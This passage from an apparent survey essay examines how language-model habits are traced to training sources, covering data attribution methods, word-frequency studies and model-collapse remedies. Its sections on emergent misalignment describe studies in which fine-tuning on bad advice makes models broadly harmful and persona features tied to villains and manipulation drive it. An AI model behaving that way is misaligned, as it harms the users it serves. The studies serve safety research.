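A developer with access to its own training records can trace a word's origin much further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. Responses in that style therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

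OpenAI then compared outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them. During training, the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and that model used the words even more, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

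It is therefore fairly clear which training stage the habit began in, and earlier models' outputs probably helped pass it on. OpenAI did not report testing the role of those outputs by retraining GPT-5.5 without those examples. Its account also does not explain why the reward favoured goblins over other playful images. Still, an outsider who saw only the models' answers could not have found the reward.

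### Did annotators' English spread "delve"?

AI companies often hire annotators in lower-wage countries to rate answers or write examples. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern argued in a *Guardian* newsletter, republished by AOL as *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, that ChatGPT had picked up "delve" from such workers. He wrote that the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, but gave no figures. The only worker he named was a content moderator in Kenya. Nigerians whose posts appeared on the news site TheCable that month also said that "delve" was ordinary usage in Nigeria.

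Nigerian annotators' familiarity with a word is not enough to support the theory that a model learned to favour it from their feedback. The theory holds only if the word is more common in Nigerian English than in similar writing from elsewhere and Nigerians provided a substantial share of the feedback. They must also have favoured answers containing the word more than other annotators did, and the model must have changed as a result.

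The evidence on frequency is mixed. Juzek and Ward searched samples of several varieties of English, most of them about a million words long, and found no variety in which the focal words were especially common. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian as in American English. But the Nigerian sample of about 400,000 words contained only five occurrences, which one or two writers could have produced.

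Companies rarely disclose who their annotators are, so Chooi made use of the fact that the data company Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta had used Scale AI. He compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred in the models' output and in the two kinds of English. After its later training, Llama 2 moved closer to Nigerian English and used fewer contractions, whereas Llama 3.1 moved further from Nigerian English.

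Annotators or other changes in Meta's training could have caused this difference. The texts may also differ in genre, so Llama 2 may simply have become more formal. The Nigerian collection was all written English, while the word pairs typical of the American one included "do you" and "I was", which suggests more conversation and storytelling.

The counts for "delve" do not support the theory. The tuned Llama 2 used it 7 times in about 224,000 word pairs, while the tuned Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, used it 12 times in about 244,000. Chooi rightly considers these numbers too small to settle the matter.

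Juzek and Ward's later rating experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group from countries such as the United States or Britain. Chooi proposes a more direct test, in which annotators from different countries train identical copies of one instruction-tuned model.

The theory would also need to explain why similar habits appear in other languages. Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences in 34 languages and compared its endings with the human ones. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the languages. Juzek suggests that a preference learned mainly in English could spread to other languages through shared representations, so the result does not rule out an influence from annotators' English.

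### Uptake in human writing and speech

The web has also changed since ChatGPT appeared. Bestvater and colleagues counted several markers of chatbot style on English pages published after its release. The table shows occurrences per 10,000 words, averaged over six months. An Oxford comma is the comma before the last item in a list. The vocabulary count covers words such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry".

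| Period | Em dashes | Oxford commas | AI vocabulary | "It's not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| Late 2023 | 4.2 | 42.6 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| Late 2024 | 4.6 | 44.1 | 23.6 | 2.1 |
| Early 2026 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 2.4 |

The vocabulary count nearly doubled during 2023 and then grew slowly, whereas em dashes became much more common only after 2024. New models with different writing styles may explain the timing, since Freeburg found that GPT-4.1 used more than twice as many em dashes as the older GPT-4o. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a similar rise in medical preprints. These counts cannot distinguish a chatbot's sentence from one by a person who has picked up its style.

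The same problem affects newspapers. Juzek took the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each language and compared how often they appeared in news before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more common in 26 of 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. However, the mix of news sites changed over time, and the words became much less common in Persian, Japanese and Korean.

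Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted a chatbot's words, because speakers can't paste them in. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Words associated with chatbots became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms hardly changed in frequency. The increase for "delve" was not significant, and "realm" and "crucial" became less common.

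Anderson and colleagues used the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but the number of words differed. The share of words from Lex Fridman's podcast rose from about 21% to 31%, which could have affected the result. Some words may also have spread for other reasons. "Align", for example, is common in discussions of AI safety.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reduces some of these problems. It is a much larger study, now covering 824,634 podcast episodes, with data up to April 2026. The researchers trained a classifier to exclude scripted speech. They estimated how each word's use would have developed without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that had similar histories.

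In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, as people learned to associate the word with chatbots and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their estimates, although the evidence was clear for only 13.

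The researchers also tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed a pattern. Random assignment makes this good evidence that chatbots can influence word choice, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts beyond a single session.

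### What old text can still settle

A frequent word in a newer training corpus may come from a chatbot's web page, from a person who has picked up the word, or from a teacher model that wrote training examples. A small share of synthetic text can dominate the count. If ChatGPT-3.5 wrote 5% of a collection of abstracts and people wrote the rest as they did in 2020, "delves" would occur

0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05 × 183 ≈ 9.4

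times per million words. That is about 45 times the human rate, and ChatGPT would have written 98% of the occurrences.

A new base model could learn this higher rate in pretraining. A researcher who compared that model with its tuned version might find no increase and conclude that preference training did not contribute to the habit. That could be true of the new model even if preference training caused the habit in ChatGPT. Repeated training on a model's own output can also make stock expressions more common, as happened with "however" and similar words in small models, so a high count might not reflect anyone's preference.

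Removing all chatbot pages would not fully restore the old baseline. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of the models. The measured changes in speech are modest compared with the 68-fold rise of "delves" in abstracts, so people's adoption of chatbot words probably affects the counts much less than pasted text does. Still, a text written entirely by a person can contain a chatbot's favourite words.

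Text dated before 2022 can show how often people used a word in a particular genre or country before chatbots were common. This is enough to reject some proposed human sources and to identify words that were already spreading. It cannot show how human usage would have changed since then without chatbots, and it is less reliable for languages with a lot of old machine-translated text.

Researchers can also use old text to test new models. Juzek split news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, so that each model-written ending had a known human counterpart. But those sentences may have been in the models' training data, which could make the models' habits look weaker or stronger than they are.

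A developer could also pretrain a model only on text from before 2022 and then apply a modern preference stage. If the model developed the same verbal habits, they can arise without text from earlier chatbots. The experiment would not show how an existing model acquired them, because that model's training data might have contained them.

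## Why is it hard to trace behaviour to its sources through synthetic text?

Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a model's behaviour, something that counting words in old text does not show. These methods can rank only the text that the model itself trained on. If another model wrote that text, applying them to the first model does not identify the human sources that the other model learned from.

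### Removing an example and training again

Attribution starts from a counterfactual question: how would the model behave if certain examples had been missing from its training data? Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, express the answer as a difference in loss, which is the model's prediction error. If *S* is a set of training examples and *q* is a test question, the influence of *S* is

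(loss on *q* after training without *S*) − (loss on *q* after training with *S*).

A positive result means the examples helped the model predict the right answer. Calculating the result exactly takes a new training run for every set of examples. A developer with a billion documents would need a billion extra runs to test each document once, and more to average out chance differences between runs.

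Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Statisticians first used them to find measurements that have an unusually large effect on a result. Suppose every training example has a weight of 1. The influence of example *m* is the rate at which the behaviour changes as the weight of *m* increases:

influence of *m* = −∇φ(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*θ*, *m*).

Here *θ* is the trained model's parameters, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The loss on example *m* is ℓ(*θ*, *m*). ∇ denotes a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each parameter increases slightly, and ᵀ denotes a transpose, which turns the list from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the total training loss changes with each parameter, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. The product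 −*H*⁻¹∇ℓ is the direction the parameters would move if example *m* counted for slightly more. Multiplying by ∇φ gives how much that movement would increase the behaviour.

A model that learns the average of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 has one parameter, *θ* = 5. Let the loss for each number be half its squared distance from *θ*, and let φ be the average itself. For the number 10, the gradient of the loss is 5 − 10 = −5. *H* is 5, because each of the five numbers contributes 1, and ∇φ is 1. The estimated influence is −1 × 1/5 × (−5) = 1. Removing the 10 lowers the average by 1.25, from 5 to 3.75, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size.

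Language models fit the theory less well because its derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which Tailor and colleagues consider unrealistic. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would also have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. Gradient tracing takes even less computation because it leaves out *H* and compares the two gradients directly. One version, TracIn, adds up the comparisons at several points saved during training. In the example above, a single comparison would give the number 10 a score of 5, which is useful for ranking the numbers but does not estimate how far the average would move.

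All these scores are approximations, so the best test is to delete the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and compare the result with the result of deleting random examples instead.

### Which bad advice makes a model misaligned?

Attribution has worked fairly well on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and had another model judge how many answers were harmful. They ranked the examples with influence functions, deleted a fifth of them and trained again, with 12 runs for each version. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

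| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking therefore contained information that a harmfulness rating did not. But even training only on the lowest-scoring examples made a model misaligned, and a random 5% of the data caused about as much misalignment as the whole set. The examples were largely interchangeable, which limits how much any one of them can matter.

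Influence also depended on the model. Influence rankings from repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation of what made an example influential. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the model less than selecting by influence score. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranked examples by their effect on misalignment, checked the rankings by retraining, and found that examples of the same type differed in their effects.

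### From the student's text to the teacher's sources

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) states that language models wrote all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. A high attribution score for a piece of bad advice therefore identifies a synthetic example but not the human text from which the teacher model learned to give such advice.

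Reaching the human text requires a second attribution, from the teacher's output to the teacher's own training data. If the effects are small and add up, the influence of a human page *h* on the student is approximately

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + ... + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ,

with one term for each of the *n* documents that the teacher wrote. In each term, *a* is the document's influence on the student's behaviour, and *b* is the influence of page *h* on the log-probability that the teacher would write that document. An analyst can calculate every *a* from the student and its corpus. Every *b* requires the teacher's parameters and training text, along with the prompts and sampling settings that produced the documents.

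Even with full access, the result is noisy because the teacher generates its corpus by random sampling. A second sample would contain different documents and give a different total. If the teacher was also trained on synthetic text, the analyst needs another set of influences for each earlier model.

Outsiders seldom have even the first set of training text, because few companies publish theirs. Vetter and colleagues studied four models with public weights but had to search a public web collection instead of the companies' training data. They could identify the kind of page that might have shaped the models, but they couldn't tell whether any particular page was in the training data.

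Developers can lack records too when they use other companies' models to write training text, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano.

### Three pages and 10,000 paraphrases

Rephrasing can also spread influence so thinly that no document seems important. Suppose that three human pages make a certain claim and ten documents contradict it. Suppose also that a model repeats the claim with probability

*c* / (*c* + 10),

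where *c* is the number of training documents that make the claim. A model trained on the original pages repeats it 23.1% of the time. Removing one of the three pages lowers this to 16.7%, so each page has a clear effect.

Now a teacher rephrases the three pages 10,000 times, and the student trains on the paraphrases instead of the originals. The student repeats the claim 99.9% of the time. Removing one paraphrase lowers that rate by about 0.00001 percentage points, far too little to measure. Removing 5,000 lowers it only to 99.8%.

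Adding up the 10,000 individual scores gives only about 0.1 percentage points, even though removing all the paraphrases would eliminate the claim. Tailor and colleagues point out that adding scores this way ignores interactions between examples, including those between near-duplicates.

The three human pages get no score because they are not in the student's corpus. But without them, the teacher would have had nothing to rephrase and the student would not have learned the claim, so they are responsible for the whole effect under the counterfactual definition.

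### Several routes to one behaviour

A behaviour may have more than one sufficient cause, so finding one does not rule out others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same broad misalignment after fine-tuning on various synthetic datasets and after reinforcement learning. If two stages of a model's training can each produce a behaviour, it may persist when either one is removed, and an analyst who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

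Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing a human source. They fine-tuned models on harmful medical, legal or security advice and used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that became more active. Many of these features were related to jailbreaks, sarcasm or manipulation. When they strengthened one of them in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, up to 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

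The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This suggests that the models had learned to represent such characters from stories and blog posts, and that the later fine-tuning made the models behave like those characters.

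However, training on the human documents did not reliably reproduce the behaviour. Training on documents that a model had cleaned up and matched with prompts produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was instead trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. With questions and answers inspired by random documents, 4.0% were misaligned.

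The subject matter therefore had an effect, but so did turning it into questions and answers. No version used questions and answers written by people, so the experiment does not show whether the format or the model's phrasing caused the second effect. It also does not show that the top-ranked documents created the features, because the researchers ranked documents by activation and did not retrain a model without the top-ranked ones. They call this part of the work correlational.

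### Attribution when a model writes its own training text

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers throughout training and learns from the rewards they receive. The training text is therefore synthetic, and the model that writes it changes at every step. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some answers containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus.

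In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining made the behaviour 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. The rewarded answers therefore contributed to the behaviour, and a good attribution method should have been able to find them.

Nautiyal took as many top-ranked answers as there were rewarded ones and counted how many of them had been rewarded. The table compares the best of the methods that looked for "QZXBT" with a ranking by gradient size, which ignored the behaviour.

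| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The methods had only identified the steps at which the model learned something, which made them all look four times as good as chance. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing when the rewards are equal. The bonuses made the rewards differ, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. Among the early steps at which the model did learn, no method was clearly better than chance.

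Scores for individual answers were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. With a new batch of answers from the same model, the score of 0.62 fell to 0.53, which was indistinguishable from chance. Nautiyal had to use newly generated answers for this test because the training logs contained only digital fingerprints of the original text.

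Gradients for the word "QZXBT" alone pointed in the expected direction in all three runs, so attribution to short passages may work better than attribution to whole answers. The experiment used one small model and one artificial word. A diffuse habit such as flattery could be harder to trace, because no single word would mark it.

### When the text shows no trace

In subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a preference from numbers or unrelated sentences, so searching the training text for the subject of that preference will not find the cause. Gradient-based attribution is better suited to this case because it does not depend on what the text is about. But Xu (2026) found in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* that the influence of such data also depends on what the student trains on afterwards.

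The optimiser is the program that adjusts a model's parameters. Many optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, the first moment, and use it for each adjustment. A typical rule is

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest gradient.

After 24 more steps, a gradient still has about 8% of its initial weight in the average. Training data can therefore continue to change a model for a while after the developer has removed that data.

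Xu trained one copy of a small Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls, and a second copy on numbers from a neutral teacher. Transferring only the running average from the first copy to the second left the second's parameters and output unchanged at first. Differences appeared and grew as training continued on data unconnected to the owl-preferring teacher. Transferring the parameters as well reproduced almost the whole effect on behaviour.

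The same stored trace could strengthen or weaken the preference for owls, depending on how training continued. In three specially designed continuations, the trace's average effects on Xu's preference score were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. Xu also ran 42 ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data, and the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. A calculation that followed the trace through each continuation predicted the sign of the effect correctly every time.

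The influence of an owl-related example is therefore not fixed, and an analyst cannot determine it from the text, or even from the model when it was trained on the example. The analyst also needs the later training data and the optimiser's state, which developers do not normally publish with a model's weights. Xu followed small models for only eight to sixteen updates after the owl data ended, so it is unknown how much the effect matters in a long training run.

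### Can a student's habits identify its teacher?

Identifying a student model's teacher requires much less access, because an investigator can compare the models' answers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) introduced this problem and found that similar wording and low perplexity did not reliably identify the teacher, but sequences of parts of speech worked better. For example, "The student solved the problem" has the sequence determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. A classifier based on these sequences did much better than the 20% expected by chance but still made many mistakes.

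Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, improved on this with a method called SCOUT. It counts patterns of three to five parts of speech in each possible teacher's answers and ignores those that all the candidates use about equally. For each candidate it then calculates

(student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of those distances.

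The lowest score indicates the likely teacher. For example, a student might be at a distance of 0.20 from candidate A, while the other candidates average 0.18 from A with a spread of 0.02. Its score for A is then +1. If the same student is at a distance of 0.25 from B, while the other candidates average 0.35 from B with a spread of 0.05, its score for B is −2. B is the better guess even though the student is closer to A, because the other candidates are also close to A.

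Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other developers had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve, with both mathematical and conversational questions. The older classifier did so for nine models with mathematical questions and only one with conversational questions. Since all twelve models had the same teacher, this is strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1's style persists but weaker evidence about other teachers. In a separate test with three teachers and 19 newly trained students, SCOUT identified the correct teacher for 18 students with mathematical questions and 15 with conversational questions. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, SCOUT never wrongly named another model.

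*ReasonOps* (2026) offers independent support. It used a classifier to identify which of 12 models had written a piece of reasoning. The classifier mislabelled one student of DeepSeek-R1 as another in 41% of cases and made the reverse error in 29%, although one student was built on Llama and the other on Qwen.

SCOUT still depends on having the right candidate teachers. Jang and colleagues report that accuracy fell sharply when the candidate list contained several closely related models, and that further fine-tuning can erase the signs of an earlier teacher. A developer may therefore have used a teacher even if SCOUT does not detect it.

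When a second model rephrases a text, the model that first wrote it also becomes harder to identify. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven models had written a text about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time for original texts, 53.1% after another model had paraphrased them, and 29.0% after a model had rewritten them in the style of company reports. The models' texts could still be distinguished almost perfectly from the human comparison texts. An investigator may therefore be able to tell that a corpus is synthetic but not which model supplied its content.

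General-purpose models can now make such guesses without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its accuracy was at most 35% for eight other companies. The tested models usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. The researchers suggest that distillation may be the reason. But similar web data or fine-tuning could also make two models alike, and a model may default to naming a famous company when the source is unclear.

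*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by unusual one-word answers, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". Of 96 online services tested, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. The method is also meant to help buyers check whether one company's model derives from another's, but a match does not show how habits passed from one model to the other.

A model's mistaken claim to be another model is weaker evidence of where its behaviour came from. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models in ways designed to confuse them about their identity. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 82% to almost none. Between two successive versions, it fell from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that developers may have trained the newer versions more thoroughly to state their identity.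 If so, a correct answer is little evidence of how a model learned its other habits.

A model's false answer about its identity may also result from the question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of all models were trained on Claude's text, and 30% of those models and 10% of the others claimed to be Claude, a model that made the claim would have only a 43% chance of having been trained on Claude's text.

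### When generated text is easier to trace

A developer who keeps good records may be able to trace generated text more easily than web text. A web page may contain sentences that its author copied or translated from pages that no longer exist. For each generated document, the developer can log the source page, the prompt, the version of the teacher model and the random seed, a number that fixes the choices during sampling. With the same software and hardware, the developer may be able to regenerate the document.

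Such a log would solve much of the problem with the 10,000 paraphrases. The developer could find all the documents based on the three pages, delete them together and retrain the student. SYNTH's questions and answers start from Wikipedia passages, so grouping them by article would allow this kind of test.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, ran a similar test on a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A program generated 5,000 artificial training tasks and recorded how it made each one. The researchers ranked the tasks by influence, removed some and retrained the model. They measured how often the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one on 22 real datasets.

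| Tasks removed (5%) | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Most influential | −0.013 |
| Random | −0.002 on average |
| Least influential | +0.003 |

The records of how each task was made were useful for checking the rankings, but they could not replace retraining. Some tasks contained a shortcut, a misleading clue to the answer. Gradient tracing was better than influence functions at ranking these tasks highly for shortcut-related behaviour, but removing the tasks that influence functions ranked highest had a larger effect on that behaviour. Knowing how a task was made is therefore not enough to determine how much it affected the model.

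Researchers can apply the same general method to language models by keeping a fixed corpus, recording how each document was made, deleting groups of documents and retraining. They cannot assume the effects will be the same size, since the model tested was small and learned from tables. The artificial tasks also came from a program with known settings, whereas a teacher model writes synthetic text partly from what it learned in its own training. Researchers can use a log to match a paraphrase to its source page, but not to find where the teacher model learned a fact that was not on the page.

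Rankings of task types were slightly more consistent between runs than rankings of individual tasks (0.91 compared with 0.85). If the same is true of text, developers may be able to trace behaviour more reliably to a teacher or a type of prompt than to a single document.

### Audits, credit and claims about human language

An auditor investigating harmful behaviour is usually more likely to identify a training stage or a synthetic dataset than the human text behind it. OpenAI needed internal training records to discover the reward that favoured goblins. Without such records, auditors should at least compare their rankings of the training data with a simple baseline, such as gradient size, and repeat the analysis on several runs. Nautiyal recommends both, because the result of a single run can be wrong. Removing the highest-ranked data and retraining the model is more convincing, but few outsiders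 have the data or the computing power.

Tailor and colleagues mention compensation for creative work as one use of attribution, but training on synthetic text could leave authors uncredited. In the earlier example of the novelist's phrase, if a student learned the phrase only from a teacher's answers, attribution would give the novel no score, however often the student repeated the phrase. A payment scheme based on the student's training data would credit whoever supplied the teacher's answers. Scores can also be manipulated. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that one participant in a joint training project could inflate its own score without making the model less accurate. Logs that connect generated documents to their source pages would provide a better basis for payment, though they would miss authors whose work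 reached the teacher only through its own training.

Researchers also use language models to study what can be learned from human language. If a model trained on mixed web text uses a rare construction correctly, it may have learned the construction from human writing or from thousands of regular examples written by another model. The origin of the expressions it uses most often is just as unclear, as the history of "delve" suggests. Testing what a model can learn from human text alone requires training one from scratch on a documented human corpus.

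## What prevents collapse, and what preserves the record of origins?

Keeping a model from degrading and recording where its training text came from are separate problems, and a developer can solve either without solving the other. Each remedy therefore has to be tested for both.

### Keeping and weighting human text

Keeping the original human text is the best-supported protection against collapse. It also helps with tracing, because attribution methods can rank pages that are still in the corpus. But developers cannot always keep old data, since privacy law may require them to delete it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) analyses this case. Each new model learns from a fresh batch of human data and from the previous model's output, and the developer chooses how to weight the two.

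In the earlier example of the mean, suppose each round has *n* human numbers and *m* synthetic ones, and let *w* be the weight of the human average. Then

new error = *w*² × *s*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)² × (old error + *s*²/*m*).

Writing *k* for *n*/*m*, the error settles at

(*s*²/*n*) × (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²*k*) / (2*w* − *w*²),

and the best constant weight is

*w* = (√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*) / 2.

With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, this weight is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table compares the best weighting with simple pooling, which gives every number equal weight. It shows each error as a multiple of the error from one batch of human numbers alone.

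| Synthetic numbers per human number | Best human weight | Error | Human weight when pooled | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 9% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.50 |

Synthetic data helps here because the previous model learned from human batches that the developer no longer has. Pooling loses much of this benefit when most of the data is synthetic. Human data also needs enough weight when the model must learn the variance as well as the mean. With 100 synthetic numbers per round, the expected error in the variance grows without limit if human data gets less than about 1% of the weight.

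Keeping the old human data is still much better. After 20 rounds with equal amounts of human and synthetic data, the best constant weight gives an error of about 0.62, whereas averaging all 20 human batches would give 0.05. He et al. attribute the difference to the loss of old data and show that weights chosen for a known number of rounds can make up much of the difference.

The same formula holds for large samples in a broad family of regression models, but nobody has shown that it gives the best weight for a neural language model. The developer must also be able to tell human data from synthetic data, and He and colleagues suggest using watermarks or detectors to do so. Weighting therefore depends on provenance, but only on whether each text is human or synthetic. It doesn't require or preserve a record of which model wrote a text or which pages that model learned from.

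### Changing how models generate and learn

*ForTIFAI*, since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a remedy that needs no labels, a change to training called truncated cross-entropy. Ordinary training makes every correct token slightly more probable. The truncated version skips any token the model already assigns a probability above 0.9. Models are unusually confident about text they generated themselves, so skipping these tokens should reduce that text's influence.

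The researchers tested this on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text, and they added a new batch of human text. With ordinary training, accuracy on questions about the first batch fell below 75% between the first and second rounds of rewriting. With truncated training, accuracy took about three rounds to fall that far. The paper gives the improvement as 2.3-fold in its abstract and 1.7-fold in its conclusion.

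Results on broader tests are less impressive. After five rounds of rewriting Wikipedia text, the Llama model averaged 61.1% with truncated training and 59.4% with ordinary training. But truncated training was already ahead, by 67.8% to 65.9%, when all the text was human. Because its lead did not grow, much of the benefit seems unrelated to collapse. The lead did grow on recall of facts from the training text, from 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

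In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) examined how such remedies affect a model's confidence. For five rounds, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became overconfident. Among the fifth of its answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

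Truncated training prevented the overconfidence. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset made the model underconfident, with its average confidence 19 percentage points below its accuracy. A simple rescaling of the probabilities corrected most of this. The experiment can't show which remedy best preserves knowledge, because the model lost hardly any accuracy even without one.

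Sumit and colleagues traced the overconfidence to two common practices: training twice on each answer, and using top-p sampling to generate it. Neither is necessary. When a model trains on random samples from its own unaltered distribution, each token gets a push towards higher probability as often as the model would write it. These pushes cancel out on average:

Σ *p* × ∇ ln *p* = Σ ∇*p* = ∇1 = 0,

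where the sum covers all possible tokens and the last step holds because their probabilities always add up to 1. In a run with one pass per answer and no top-p limit, the model's uncertainty about its next token stayed flat, whereas it fell by 60% in the standard loop. The researchers ran this version only once. The pushes also cancel only on average, so a rare word can still disappear by chance.

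Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) found in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* that sampling from the full distribution does not suit every model. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text and then, for nine generations, on continuations that the previous generation had written. Perplexity on human text started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2, and the table shows it after the ninth generation.

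| How the models generated text | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 83 | 90 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Only the 50 most likely tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Full distribution | 59 | 15 |

SmolLM2 hardly declined with full sampling, but GPT-2 drifted into long, incoherent text. The unlikely tokens in a weaker model's distribution probably include more mistakes as well as more rare language. None of these changes to generation or training records origins.

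### How good must a verifier be?

Developers usually train on only some of what a model writes, selected by a verifier, which may be a person, another model or a program that checks answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed why this can work. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. The model could often produce a good answer but could not identify it. Its first answer was within 1% of the correct values 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate only 19% of the time.

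A verifier does not have to be perfect. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability *p*. The verifier keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which means that *p* must be below

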